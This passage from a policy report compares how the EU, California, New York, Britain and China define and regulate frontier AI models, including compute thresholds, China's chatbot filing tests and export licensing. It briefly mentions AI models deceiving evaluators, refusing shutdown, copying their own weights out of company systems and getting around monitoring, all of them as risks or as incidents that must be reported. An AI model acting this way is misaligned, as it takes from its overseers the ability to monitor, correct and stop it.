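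The final test in the table prevents the start-up from passing by making its chatbot refuse every political question. The chatbot must answer questions on subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. The start-up must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for detecting forbidden material and update it every week.

The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before other software processes it, so the start-up cannot pass by adding a strict filter to a model that often gives unacceptable answers. In this respect the procedure tests the model, even though the law regulates the service. But 90% is an average over all 31 risks. In a bank of 2,000 questions, the standard requires at least 50 on terrorism and extremism. A model that failed all 50 would lose only 2.5 percentage points and could still pass.

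The start-up can run these tests itself or hire an outside firm. China Briefing reports that outside firms charge 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to handle a generative AI filing. Regulators and independent evaluators also use the standard as a reference, so local or national officials can repeat the tests with their own questions.

The CAC's notices give the number of completed filings but not the application dates, so they do not show how long the process takes. Baidu released its chatbot Ernie Bot on August 31, 2023, only 16 days after the Measures took effect. But Baidu had been able to read the final text for about seven weeks by then and may have started preparing even earlier, so a start-up filing for the first time should probably allow more than 16 days.

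After the launch, the start-up must display the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page. The standard also calls for a new in-house safety assessment after important updates to the model. A new device can also lead to another filing. Apple Intelligence completed filing for two further settings, tablets and laptops, according to a November headline on the financial news site that published Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). A rule that classified models would not need to distinguish phones from tablets.

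### Registration and the official counts

The start-up would face a simpler process if it built its chatbot on someone else's filed model. An application that directly calls a filed model's capabilities, through a programming interface or otherwise, needs only to register with the local cyberspace office, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of November 20, 2026 (*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*). The word "directly" suggests that a company that had substantially retrained the filed model might need its own full filing, but the notice does not settle the point.

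By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). Filings rose by two-thirds in ten months while registrations more than doubled, as one would expect if more companies were building on models that others had already filed. As of January, Beijing accounted for more than 200 filings, about 30% of the national total (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide*, 2026).

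These totals count services, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) points out that they do not equal the number of models developed or of companies in the industry. A developer can file several services, and many applications can use the same model. Most of the 1,245 filed services must be well behind the frontier, whereas the American state laws probably affect only a handful of companies.

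### Filed chatbots and unfiled frontier models

Under these rules, a weak model can need a government check that a much stronger one does not. If the start-up trained its model with 10^22 operations, the model would be below even the European Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, but the start-up would still have to file its public chatbot. Another Chinese company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and used it only to write its own software would have nothing to file, even if the model could hack into other companies' systems. California's law would require such a company to assess the risks of internal use if its group's revenue exceeded $500 million.

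If the second company later turned its model into a public chatbot, it would have to file and meet the same pass marks for the same 31 risks as the start-up, however capable its model was.

The rules apply less clearly to developers that publish their models' weights. The standard defines providers as those who offer services through interactive interfaces, programming interfaces "etc." and does not mention downloads. A laboratory that only posted its weights could argue that it was not providing a service, and that the duty to file fell on any company that used the weights to run a public chatbot in China. By the time that company filed, people elsewhere could already have copied the model.

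Leaving out models that only a company's own staff can use makes sense if the aim is to control what the public reads and hears, because those models do not influence public opinion. The gap matters only for dangers that do not depend on public use, such as theft of the model, sabotage by an employee, or an AI agent escaping a test.

### Frontier risk in law, guidance and voluntary frameworks

Chinese officials have discussed those dangers. In September 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control," according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). But the Chinese texts that mention frontier risk vary widely in legal force, and most of them are not about models.

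| Text | Legal force | What it applies to | Tier for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | Services offered to the public | None |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding | Network security, with one clause on AI | None |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, but used for filing | Services offered to the public | None |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | AI in general | Five levels of risk |
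| Draft standard on AI applications (2026) | Draft of a recommended standard | AI applications | Five levels of security |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework | Voluntary | Developers that adopt it | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
| Export catalogue (2026) | Draft, but registration already required | Transfers of technology abroad | 10^26 operations, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking |

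China dropped a comprehensive AI law from its legislative agenda for 2025, China Briefing reports, and has relied instead on pilots, standards and narrower rules. Legislators added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in amendments that took effect in January 2026. The clause commits the state to support AI research and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it does not single out any class of models. The amendments also raised penalties for violations involving data and prohibited content.

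The most detailed official account of frontier risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC's guidance. Version 2.0, from September 2025, lists loss of control as a risk and recommends "circuit breakers" that let humans stop a system. According to Hogue-Spears, the framework is nonbinding and grades systems by their level of intelligence and scale of use.

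TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework on September 14, 2026 (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). A South Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), reports that it treats AI agents and robots as separate categories of risk. Under the framework, organizations should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, require human approval for high-risk actions, and withdraw the agent's credentials when they retire it. The framework also analyzes cases in which models deceived evaluators or refused to shut down. Its list of dangers is much broader than California's and includes threats to the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of supplies because of other countries' export controls.

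TC260 is also working on a standard that would sort AI applications into five security levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major." According to China Briefing, assessors would consider where an application is used, what task it performs and how capable and autonomous it is. They would then judge how likely and how severe any harm could be. Capability would be only one factor, so a modest model that controls a power plant could rank above a more capable one that helps people write novels. China Briefing suggests that the levels might later become the basis for stricter filing or licensing.

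*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by GCSP, a security policy center in Geneva, states that TC260's framework has a dedicated tier for systems near 10^26 operations. This claim is doubtful. Version 2.0 was current when the commentary appeared in July, and neither Hogue-Spears nor China Briefing mentions a compute threshold in describing it. The OhmyNews account of version 3.0 does not mention one either.

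The Chinese text closest to a Western developer's safety policy is a voluntary framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organization, published in July 2025. It is for testing whether a model has extremely dangerous capabilities. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings, which call for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and "red lines" to mark intolerable risk, at which development or deployment should stop. The framework applies only to developers that choose to follow it, although the GCSP commentary describes it as requiring such tests before release.

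Scholars have also proposed legislation. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024) reported in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* that both the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the State Council, China's cabinet, intended to work toward a national AI law. The Academy is a research body, so its drafts have no legal effect, but they show what Chinese experts are considering.

### A compute threshold for exports

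On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce published a draft that does define a class of highly capable models. It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a license to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights and source code, if the model met any one of these tests:

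- training compute of at least 10^26 floating-point operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten, in public evaluations, for performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or another measure

The Straits Times describes the second test more narrowly, as covering models that were also trained on "important data," a Chinese legal category for information that could endanger national security or public safety if leaked.

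The ministry said it had referred to international practice, and its compute threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in Biden's 2023 order and California's law. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have passed that threshold by October 20, and that the largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations.

The parameter test covers models that the compute test misses. Many Chinese developers are short of chips and build "mixture of experts" models, which use only a small share of their parameters to process each token. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, from Alibaba, is one of four Chinese models that ChinaTalk lists as above 2 trillion parameters. Its name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters in total, of which 95 billion are active at a time. Only the active ones count in the approximation C ≈ 6PD, so the number of training tokens needed to reach 10^26 operations would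 be

D ≈ 10^26 / (6 × 95 × 10^9) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14,

or 175 trillion. That is nearly five times the 36 trillion used for the European Commission's example of a small model trained on a lot of data. The weakness of the parameter test is that developers choose the number, and one that wanted to avoid a license could stop at 1.9 trillion.

The ranking test resembles the EU's comparison with "the most advanced models," but fixes the number of models covered. It would not become outdated as models improved, since there is always a top ten. However, it could cover a mediocre model that was popular or cheap to train, and the draft does not name the organizations whose rankings would be used.

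The ministry allowed a month for comments on the licenses. Companies already have to register before exporting the listed technologies. Registration applies when a company sells the technology to a foreign owner, licenses it abroad or comes under foreign control. The Straits Times reports that running a covered model on servers overseas would also count as an export, although a provider that owned the servers might get its license automatically. Research and open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

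A ministry spokesperson said the controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk describes the part on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property, and their design supports this view. The developer of a covered model would have to state who was receiving it and for what use, but would not have to test it for dangerous capabilities before using it in China. If a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations stayed inside one Chinese company, it would need neither an export license nor a filing.

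### Content control or a gate that could be extended

Much of the evidence suggests that China's filing system controls content and does little about catastrophic risk. The 31 risks in the national standard do not include help with a biological weapon, autonomous cyberattacks or escape from human control, although "endangering national security" might cover some answers on these subjects. The tests also measure what a model writes in response to prompts rather than its capabilities. A model that refuses 95% of improper questions may still be capable of answering them, and fine-tuning can often remove the refusals.

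In a related criticism, the Russian security journalist Antipov (2026) reports in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* that only nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch. This does not prove that the others went unassessed, because companies send their filing documents to the authorities without necessarily publishing them. CSET's translators consider it unclear whether officials can enforce the standard's stricter provisions in such a competitive and fast-moving industry.

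Hogue-Spears views the same system as a working approval process, since companies already gather the evidence the government specifies, submit it before launch and wait for the result. To cover frontier risks, officials could add capability tests to the security assessment, require developers to disclose advanced cyber and autonomous abilities, and attach access conditions to a registration. They could also require a new review when a developer retrains a model or connects it to new tools. Hogue-Spears argues that these changes would require new standards but no new legal theory.

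The system already covers new kinds of products. The filings completed in September and October 2026 included three services that run on phones and one that simulates human companionship, and the national standard has a section on models installed on users' devices. This is good evidence that officials can add requirements without building a new system, but weaker evidence that they could test whether a model can design a pathogen, which takes specialists and secure facilities as well as a bank of questions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written to prepare for the planned US-China dialogue on AI, warns that bodies with regulatory authority lack the specialized capacity to evaluate frontier models.

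A new standard also could not change who has to file. It could make the test harder for a public chatbot, but the Interim Measures would still not cover models that a company kept for internal use or offered only abroad. To regulate those models, the government would have to amend the Measures or adopt another binding rule, and it may be preparing to do so. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports from early November, describes plans for AI legislation and for safety standards that begin at the development stage. The reports did not include a timetable or details of which models the standards would cover.

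## The same models under each regime

The EU, California, New York, Britain and China differ on most of the five choices involved in defining a frontier model. The table leaves out Illinois, whose definitions are almost the same as New York's.

| Regime | What it regulates | What it measures | Does the developer's size count? | What triggers the duties | Who decides doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
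| EU | Models | Training compute above 10^25, which creates a presumption; capability or impact, for designation | No | Supplying the model on the EU market, though notification can come earlier | The European Commission, subject to the EU courts |
| California | Developers, identified by the models they train | Training compute above 10^26 | Yes, with heavier duties above $500 million in group revenue | Starting to train for some duties, deployment for others | The developer, then the courts |
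| New York | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California, if the model has a link to the state | The developer, then the courts, with regulations from the Department of Financial Services |
| Britain | Nothing by statute; the AI Security Institute tests models | The Institute's judgment of accessibility and likely harm, with compute as one clue | No | None, since testing is voluntary | The Institute, for testing only |
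| China | Services | Whether the service could influence public opinion | No | Opening the service to the Chinese public | The Cyberspace Administration |

### Six test models

In hypothetical cases (a) to (d) below, a developer offers a general-purpose language model as a public chatbot in all five places. In case (e) the developer keeps the model to itself, and in case (f) it offers the chatbot only in China. The table treats New York's act as already in force.

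| Case | EU | California and New York | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 3 × 10^25 operations, developer's revenue $50 million | Presumed to have systemic risk | No duties | Testing possible | Must file |
| (b) 2 × 10^26, revenue $200 million | Presumed to have systemic risk | Basic duties | Testing likely | Must file |
| (c) 2 × 10^26, revenue $5 billion | Presumed to have systemic risk | All duties | Testing likely | Must file |
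| (d) Distilled model, 6 × 10^24, equal to (c) on benchmarks | Lower tier, unless the Commission designates it | No duties | Testing possible | Must file |
| (e) Model (c), used only inside the company | Probably no duties | All duties except those that begin at deployment | The Institute may not know of it | No filing |
| (f) Chinese chatbot, 5 × 10^22 | No duties | No duties | Testing unlikely | Must file |

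The British column contains no legal duties, only guesses about what the Institute would want to test. The entries in the Chinese column depend only on whether the public can use the service.

The start-up in case (a) would have spent about $21 million on training at Heim and Koessler's rate. Its model used three times the EU's compute threshold, so the start-up must notify the Commission and carry out the full safety duties while it waits for an answer to any rebuttal. It would probably argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI, nearly 17 times as much. The start-up would also need benchmark results to support its argument. If it neglected its duties, it could be fined up to €15 million, roughly a third of its annual revenue. The start-up has no duties under the California and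 New York laws, even if its model is one of the best in the world.

Cases (b) and (c) could involve identical models. The EU would classify them the same way because its classification ignores revenue. In California and New York, the developer earning $200 million has only the basic duties, while the one earning $5 billion has the full set. California's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to the richer developer. Cooley reports that New York's amended act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's maximum for the developer earning $5 billion would be $150 million, or 3% of its turnover.

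The distilled model in case (d) took 3% of the compute used for model (c) and performs just as well on benchmarks. Because its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP, it enters the EU's upper tier in practice only if officials notice and designate it. Until then, the developer has only the lower-tier duties. If the developer of model (c) also made the distilled one, the Commission might treat the two as a single model.

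California and New York do not count the distilled model as a frontier model. New York's repealed clause on distillation might or might not have covered it, because the clause applied only above a compute cost of $5 million. The model cost about $4.2 million at Heim and Koessler's rate, but more than $6 million at the Institute for Law & AI's higher estimate. Of the five regimes, only China's draft export rules contain a fixed test that could cover the model. If its developer were Chinese and its benchmark scores put it in the world's top ten, the company would need a license to export its core technology.

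In case (e), the American states ask for more than the EU. California requires a framework that explains how the company decides whether to use a model extensively inside the business and how it manages the risk that the model circumvents oversight. The company also sends the state summaries of its internal risk assessments, but the public does not see them because the text in AGORA exempts them from California's public-records law. New York asks for similar summaries if the company develops or runs the model at least partly in the state.

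In the EU, the result depends on whether the model is essential to a product or affects people's rights, though the scope of this test is somewhat disputed. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to regulate AI after training, cites an analysis by Matteo Pistillo that finds only narrow exceptions for AI systems used internally. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out in detail how to apply the duties to internal use.

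### Why equal thresholds would not give equal scope

Suppose California lowered its threshold to 10^25 to match the EU's. The start-up in case (a) would become a frontier developer under California law, but because its revenue is only $50 million, it would have only the basic duties and would not have to do a risk assessment. The distilled model would still be below the threshold. California would still cover the model in case (e), which the EU would probably still leave out. Nothing would change for the Chinese chatbot.

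The EU and California could also disagree about a single model if both used 10^26, because they do not count compute in the same way. Take a developer that spends 0.85 × 10^26 operations on training and another 0.20 × 10^26 on running a model to generate synthetic training data, which it keeps private. The European Commission's method adds the two:

0.85 × 10^26 + 0.20 × 10^26 = 1.05 × 10^26.

California's law does not mention synthetic data. On an ordinary reading, the Californian total is 0.85 × 10^26, so the model would be above the common threshold in the EU and below it in California.

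These amounts are plausible. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per model parameter. With 0.20 × 10^26 operations, a trillion-parameter model would generate about 10 trillion tokens, comparable to a large training set. The Commission also counts discarded samples, so far fewer tokens could end up in training.

A California court might still decide that the data generation counts, because the statute lists what the total "shall include" without saying that the list is complete. The boundary is also hard to draw. California expressly counts compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model typically generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. A developer that generates answers, filters them and fine-tunes on the best ones does something similar in separate steps, so the law might count the generation in the first case but not in the second.

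Other parts of the two methods differ as well:

- If the developer published its synthetic data, the EU would no longer count the compute used to generate it, and the European total would fall to 0.85 × 10^26.
- The EU's Act refers to floating-point operations, while California also counts integer operations. A developer that trained partly with integer arithmetic could have a higher total in California.
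- The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, whereas SB 53 does not mention a margin of error. A developer with a true total of 1.05 × 10^26 could report 0.85 × 10^26 in good faith, because adding 30% to the reported figure gives 1.105 × 10^26.

In this example, the EU's permitted error is larger than the gap that synthetic data creates between the two methods. Such a gap would affect only models close to a threshold, and it rarely matters at present because the thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

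Whether a model is covered can also depend on what it generates. The Commission's indicative criterion includes systems that generate video from text. In California, the developer of a video generator trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could plausibly argue that the model's output is too narrow for it to be a foundation model, and therefore that it is not a frontier model.

### Where real models fall

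Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about the middle of 2025, identifies 33 publicly disclosed models from a dozen developers that probably used at least 10^25 operations. Epoch gives a compute figure for 25 of them, and only two are above 10^26.

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate | Epoch AI's confidence | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California and New York)? |
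|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Almost certainly | Uncertain |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Almost certainly | Uncertain |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | High-precision | Yes | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Probably | No |
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | High-precision | On the threshold | No |
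| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Speculative | Probably | Unknown |

The table covers only compute. It does not show whether a developer has persuaded the Commission that its model is an exception, or whether the model is still on the market.

Grok-3 is clearly above California's threshold. Its estimated training compute, based on training time, available hardware and statements by xAI, is more than four times the threshold. Claude Opus 4 is harder to classify because Epoch thinks Anthropic probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations to train it, a range that includes the threshold.

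When developers disclose too little, Epoch often estimates training compute from benchmark scores. On models whose compute is known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so an outsider relying on it would have wrongly placed the model in the EU's upper tier. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 were too low by the average factor, the true figure would be 1.4 × 10^26, above California's threshold.

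These estimates are also somewhat circular. Legislators chose compute because it indicates how capable a model might be, but an outsider who infers compute from test scores is estimating it from capability. The estimate can help someone guess a model's legal status, but it adds no information about the model's abilities beyond the scores themselves.

The thresholds will cover many more models if training runs keep growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its scenarios ranged from 10 to 80 models in 2027 and from 61 to 528 in 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

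Epoch's middle scenario assumes that the compute used in the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. At that rate, the tenfold difference between the EU's threshold and California's amounts to about 18 months of growth.

The largest known training runs have grown more slowly than that assumption implies. In September 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4's as the largest, at about 5 × 10^26, hardly more than its estimate for Grok-3, which came out in February 2025. Growth may have slowed, in which case the projections are too high, or developers may have trained larger models without disclosing enough for an estimate.

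A rising number of models would be a bigger problem for the EU than for California. Developers in the EU's upper tier have to assess risks continuously for each model, although they can use one copyright policy and some safety measures for all of them. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in August 2026. Unless it grows, the 2028 forecast implies three to nine models per staff member, less any that have left the market. In California, a large developer publishes one framework covering all its frontier models and a transparency report for each new model it deploys. The state does not have to evaluate any of them.

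### Compute as a common measure

The distilled model in case (d) is the clearest argument against using compute to compare models across borders. If every government adopted the same threshold, whether 10^25 or 10^26, they would classify each model the same way, but they would all still treat the distilled model differently from its parent, even though the two perform equally well.

Better training methods create a similar problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes falling compute requirements as the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability halved every year. After one year, a developer could match model (c) with exactly 10^26 operations and would escape the American laws, which apply only above that number. After five years, it would need about 6 × 10^24, which is also below the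 EU's threshold.

Compute spent after training is harder to fit into the current definitions. A model can often answer better by working through a problem at length, or by producing many answers and selecting the best one. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who list this as one of four ways to gain capability while staying below a training threshold, along with fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and enlarging a model that has already been trained. Ansari suggests that a task requiring 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model used more compute for each answer. These figures are illustrative, but the direction is plausible. Maldonado notes that much of the cost of newer reasoning models comes from answering each query.

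The Commission counts inference, or running a trained model, toward the EU's threshold when a developer uses it to generate private training data, so Ansari slightly overstates the case in describing the threshold as silent on inference. The Commission does not count the compute spent on answering users, and it is difficult to see how a rule that classifies models before release could. Two customers can use very different amounts of compute on the same model, and the developer may not know in advance which will use more.

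Sara Hooker, another critic whom Ansari cites, goes further and argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always bring more risk. If she is right, adjusting the compute threshold from time to time would not be enough. However, compute can still help officials find some dangerous models, even if others are trained with little of it. A developer that uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model probably expects it to be very capable, and officials may reasonably want to know about it.

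The main reply to these critics is still that officials can use compute to determine whether a model is covered before training begins. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that developers give notice when they commit resources to pre-training, which requires a measure they can forecast.

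Outside verification is a limited advantage. A cloud provider or a regulator with legal powers can check a developer's figures, but the public has to rely on estimates as uncertain as Epoch's.

Compute is also easier for governments to agree on internationally, because they only have to settle what to count and where to set the threshold. To use benchmarks, they would have to choose the tests, keep the questions out of training data, and decide how long each model may work on a question and which tools it may use. Those decisions would affect the scores and therefore the classification. Governments would also have to revise them as models improved, because a test that every new model passes can no longer identify the most advanced ones.

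Many writers on both sides accept compute as a first filter. Ansari calls thresholds necessary but not sufficient. Erben and colleagues want expert groups to help review the threshold regularly. The EU comes closest to treating compute as a first filter, because its threshold only creates a presumption. California, New York and Illinois use compute as the only test of whether a foundation model is a frontier model, so they depend more on the threshold being right.

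### Differences of definition and differences of duty

For the developer in case (c), which earns $5 billion and sells everywhere, the definitions hardly conflict. The EU, California and New York all put its model in a regulated class and apply their heavier duties. The developer still has to meet several sets of requirements for one model.

Much of that work overlaps. Freshfields, a law firm, wrote after Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025 that companies already complying with the EU's rules for general-purpose models would be well placed to meet California's transparency and reporting duties. Fine concluded in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* that companies covered by both laws would need a compliance program that integrates the two. Cooley considers a single approach feasible for California and New York as long as companies allow for the remaining differences. The three commentaries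 give lawyers' expectations rather than measurements, and none estimates the cost.

The EU's requirements may also be closer to California's in practice than in statute. The Act defines systemic risk broadly, but a code of practice lists measures developers can adopt to show compliance. According to Maldonado, the code narrows systemic risk to four areas: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. California's definition of catastrophic risk has no separate category for manipulation but includes versions of the other three. A developer could therefore test a model once for dangerous biological knowledge and use the results in both places.

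A company can also reuse some of the paperwork. California accepts a transparency report as part of a larger document, such as the technical description developers often publish with a new model. But Freshfields describes the EU's system as more prescriptive and centered on submissions to regulators, while California requires a higher-level account that the public can read. A company could base both documents on the same evaluations, but would still have to write and check them separately.

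A shared definition helps least with incident reporting. Suppose thieves copy the weights of model (c) and nobody is hurt. The European Commission considers a serious breach of this kind a reportable incident, along with cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the company's systems. In California and New York, the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The company would have to report the theft in Europe but not in either state, although the laws of all three jurisdictions cover the model.

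The start-up in case (a) faces different reporting rules in the EU and California because of how each defines the models it covers. If someone stole its model and used it to injure people, the start-up would have to report the incident to the EU. California only encourages reports about foundation models below its threshold. Copying the EU's list of incidents into Californian law would not change this, because the model would still not be a frontier model.

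The start-up is also more likely than a large company to find the EU's rules expensive. It has to pay for evaluations, risk management and security that neither American state requires of it, all from its $50 million in revenue, so it might offer its model elsewhere first. To reduce that risk, the Commission encourages developers to cooperate informally with the AI Office during training so that they can release on time. It has also promised particular consideration for companies that had no model with systemic risk on the EU market before August 2025. That may help with deadlines and enforcement, but it does not exempt the start-up from the duties.

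One way a law can delay a release is by making the company wait for officials, and among the five regimes only China's filing system does this. In the EU, a developer that is ready to meet its duties can release a model without the Commission's approval, and neither American state requires approval. California allows a developer to publish its transparency report on the day of deployment. A developer might still postpone a European launch to finish its risk assessment, but that delay would result from the duties and how early it began work on them.

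The distilled model presents the opposite problem, because the definitions exempt its developer from reporting even where officials would want information. If criminals used it in a major cyberattack, the frontier laws of California and New York would not require its developer to report the incident. In the EU, only developers of upper-tier models must report serious incidents, so the duty would not apply unless the Commission had already designated the model as upper-tier. Model (c) would be in the upper tier from the start, so its developer would have to report the same attack if the criminals had used that model.

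## Mutual recognition between different definitions

A company whose model is covered by the laws of the EU, California and New York does much of the same work three times. Under mutual recognition, each government would keep its own definition and accept some of the work the company had already done for another government. How closely the definitions have to match depends on what each government accepts.

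| What a government accepts | How far the definitions must overlap |
|---|---|
| A test result | Hardly at all, if both governments care about the same capability |
| An incident report | Both laws must cover the model and the kind of incident |
| An audit | The auditor must have checked the relevant models against similar requirements |
| A classification | Almost completely, unless one class contains the other |
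| Full compliance | Almost completely, and the harms and duties must match too |

Test results are the easiest thing for one government to accept from another. If British testers find that a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, officials in Brussels or Sacramento can use the finding whether or not British law defines frontier models. But they need to know which version the testers used, whether its safeguards were on, which tools it had, and how long it could work on each task.

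An incident report also has to meet each jurisdiction's deadline. According to CSIS, the EU's code of practice gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Suppose the developer of model (c), trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, lost control of it and someone died. A report filed in Europe on the tenth day would meet California's normal 15-day limit but would miss New York's by a week.

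The lists of reportable incidents also differ. All three states require a report, even if nobody is hurt, when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. None of the EU categories that CSIS lists clearly includes such a case, so a state that relied on European reports could miss an early warning of losing control of a model.

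Audits that look alike can check different things. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will examine whether a company has followed its safety framework and whether its internal controls work. The EU's code calls for outside evaluators to test the model itself. The European Commission could accept an Illinois audit as evidence about the company's controls, but would still need an evaluation of the model.

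A government can accept a foreign classification if every model in the foreign class also falls within its own. Apart from differences in how the two laws count compute, every model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations is also above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the Commission could treat a Californian frontier model as presumed to have high-impact capabilities. This would save little work, because the developer's compute figure already shows that the model is above the EU threshold. California could not infer from a European classification that a model was above 10^26.

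The hardest form of recognition to accept is treating compliance with one jurisdiction's law as full compliance with another's. For example, a company that complied with Californian law might not have checked for large-scale manipulation, a risk the EU wants assessed.

### Models that only one side regulates

Recognition saves work only if both governments impose a similar duty on the same model. They do for model (c), so either government could accept part of the risk assessment that the model's developer wrote for the other.

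A recognition agreement would not help the start-up in case (a), whose model used 3 × 10^25 operations. The start-up owes a risk assessment in the EU but not in California, so the EU would have no Californian assessment to accept, and California would have no requirement that an EU assessment could meet.

Because the EU's threshold is lower, California could in principle accept European compliance for nearly all the frontier models that companies offer in both places, while the EU could accept Californian compliance only for models above 10^26. The main exception is models that companies keep for internal use. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before release, so California could not count on European reports about them.

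A developer can sometimes close the gap by voluntarily following a law that does not bind it. Recognition then depends on whether the other government accepts voluntary compliance.

### The state equivalence clauses

California, New York and Illinois each let a developer satisfy part of state law by following a federal rule. These equivalence clauses are the nearest existing mechanism to recognition in frontier AI law, and they work in three steps:

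1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document with requirements that are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter.
2. A developer declares to the agency that it will follow the federal rule.
3. The state treats the developer as complying for as long as it follows that rule. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks state law.

Suppose a federal law required incident reports within ten days. California's Office of Emergency Services could designate that law, and a developer that made the declaration would then report only to the federal agency. If the developer reported on the twelfth day, it would violate California's law, even though California's deadline is 15 days.

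A state can designate guidance as well as legislation, so a nonbinding federal recommendation could become enforceable against a developer that chose to follow it. The clauses also cover developers "meeting the standards stated by" a federal rule, which suggests that the rule need not apply to those developers. The June 2026 federal draft would exempt companies with revenue of $50 million or less. An exempt developer could perhaps still choose the federal standard if the federal agency accepted its reports.

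Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* says that the California and New York clauses recognizing federal rules cover only incident reporting, while Illinois's also covers safety frameworks and audits. Illinois also sets stricter conditions. According to the Illinois General Assembly's text, the federal rule must match the state's on incident reporting, address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way and require equivalent independent audits. A federal law about incident reports alone could therefore qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois.

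The text from the New York State Senate requires a developer that uses the clause to send the state a copy of each federal incident report when it sends the original. California has no such requirement and would depend on the federal agency to forward the reports.

The reporting deadline could also affect which states can designate the federal rule. The June draft allowed 15 days for a normal incident report, as California does. If Congress enacted that deadline, California could probably designate the rule, but New York and Illinois, which allow only 72 hours, probably could not.

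The states have no federal statute to designate because, as Tam reports in *United States*, the proposals for mandatory federal requirements have yet to become law. One of them is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes a published safety framework and an annual independent audit, so the bill could be a candidate for designation even in Illinois.

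As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released a revised outline on November 19, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The equivalence clauses would then matter mainly where the state and federal laws were close, because a state whose law survives for being clearly stricter could hardly find the federal rule substantially equivalent.

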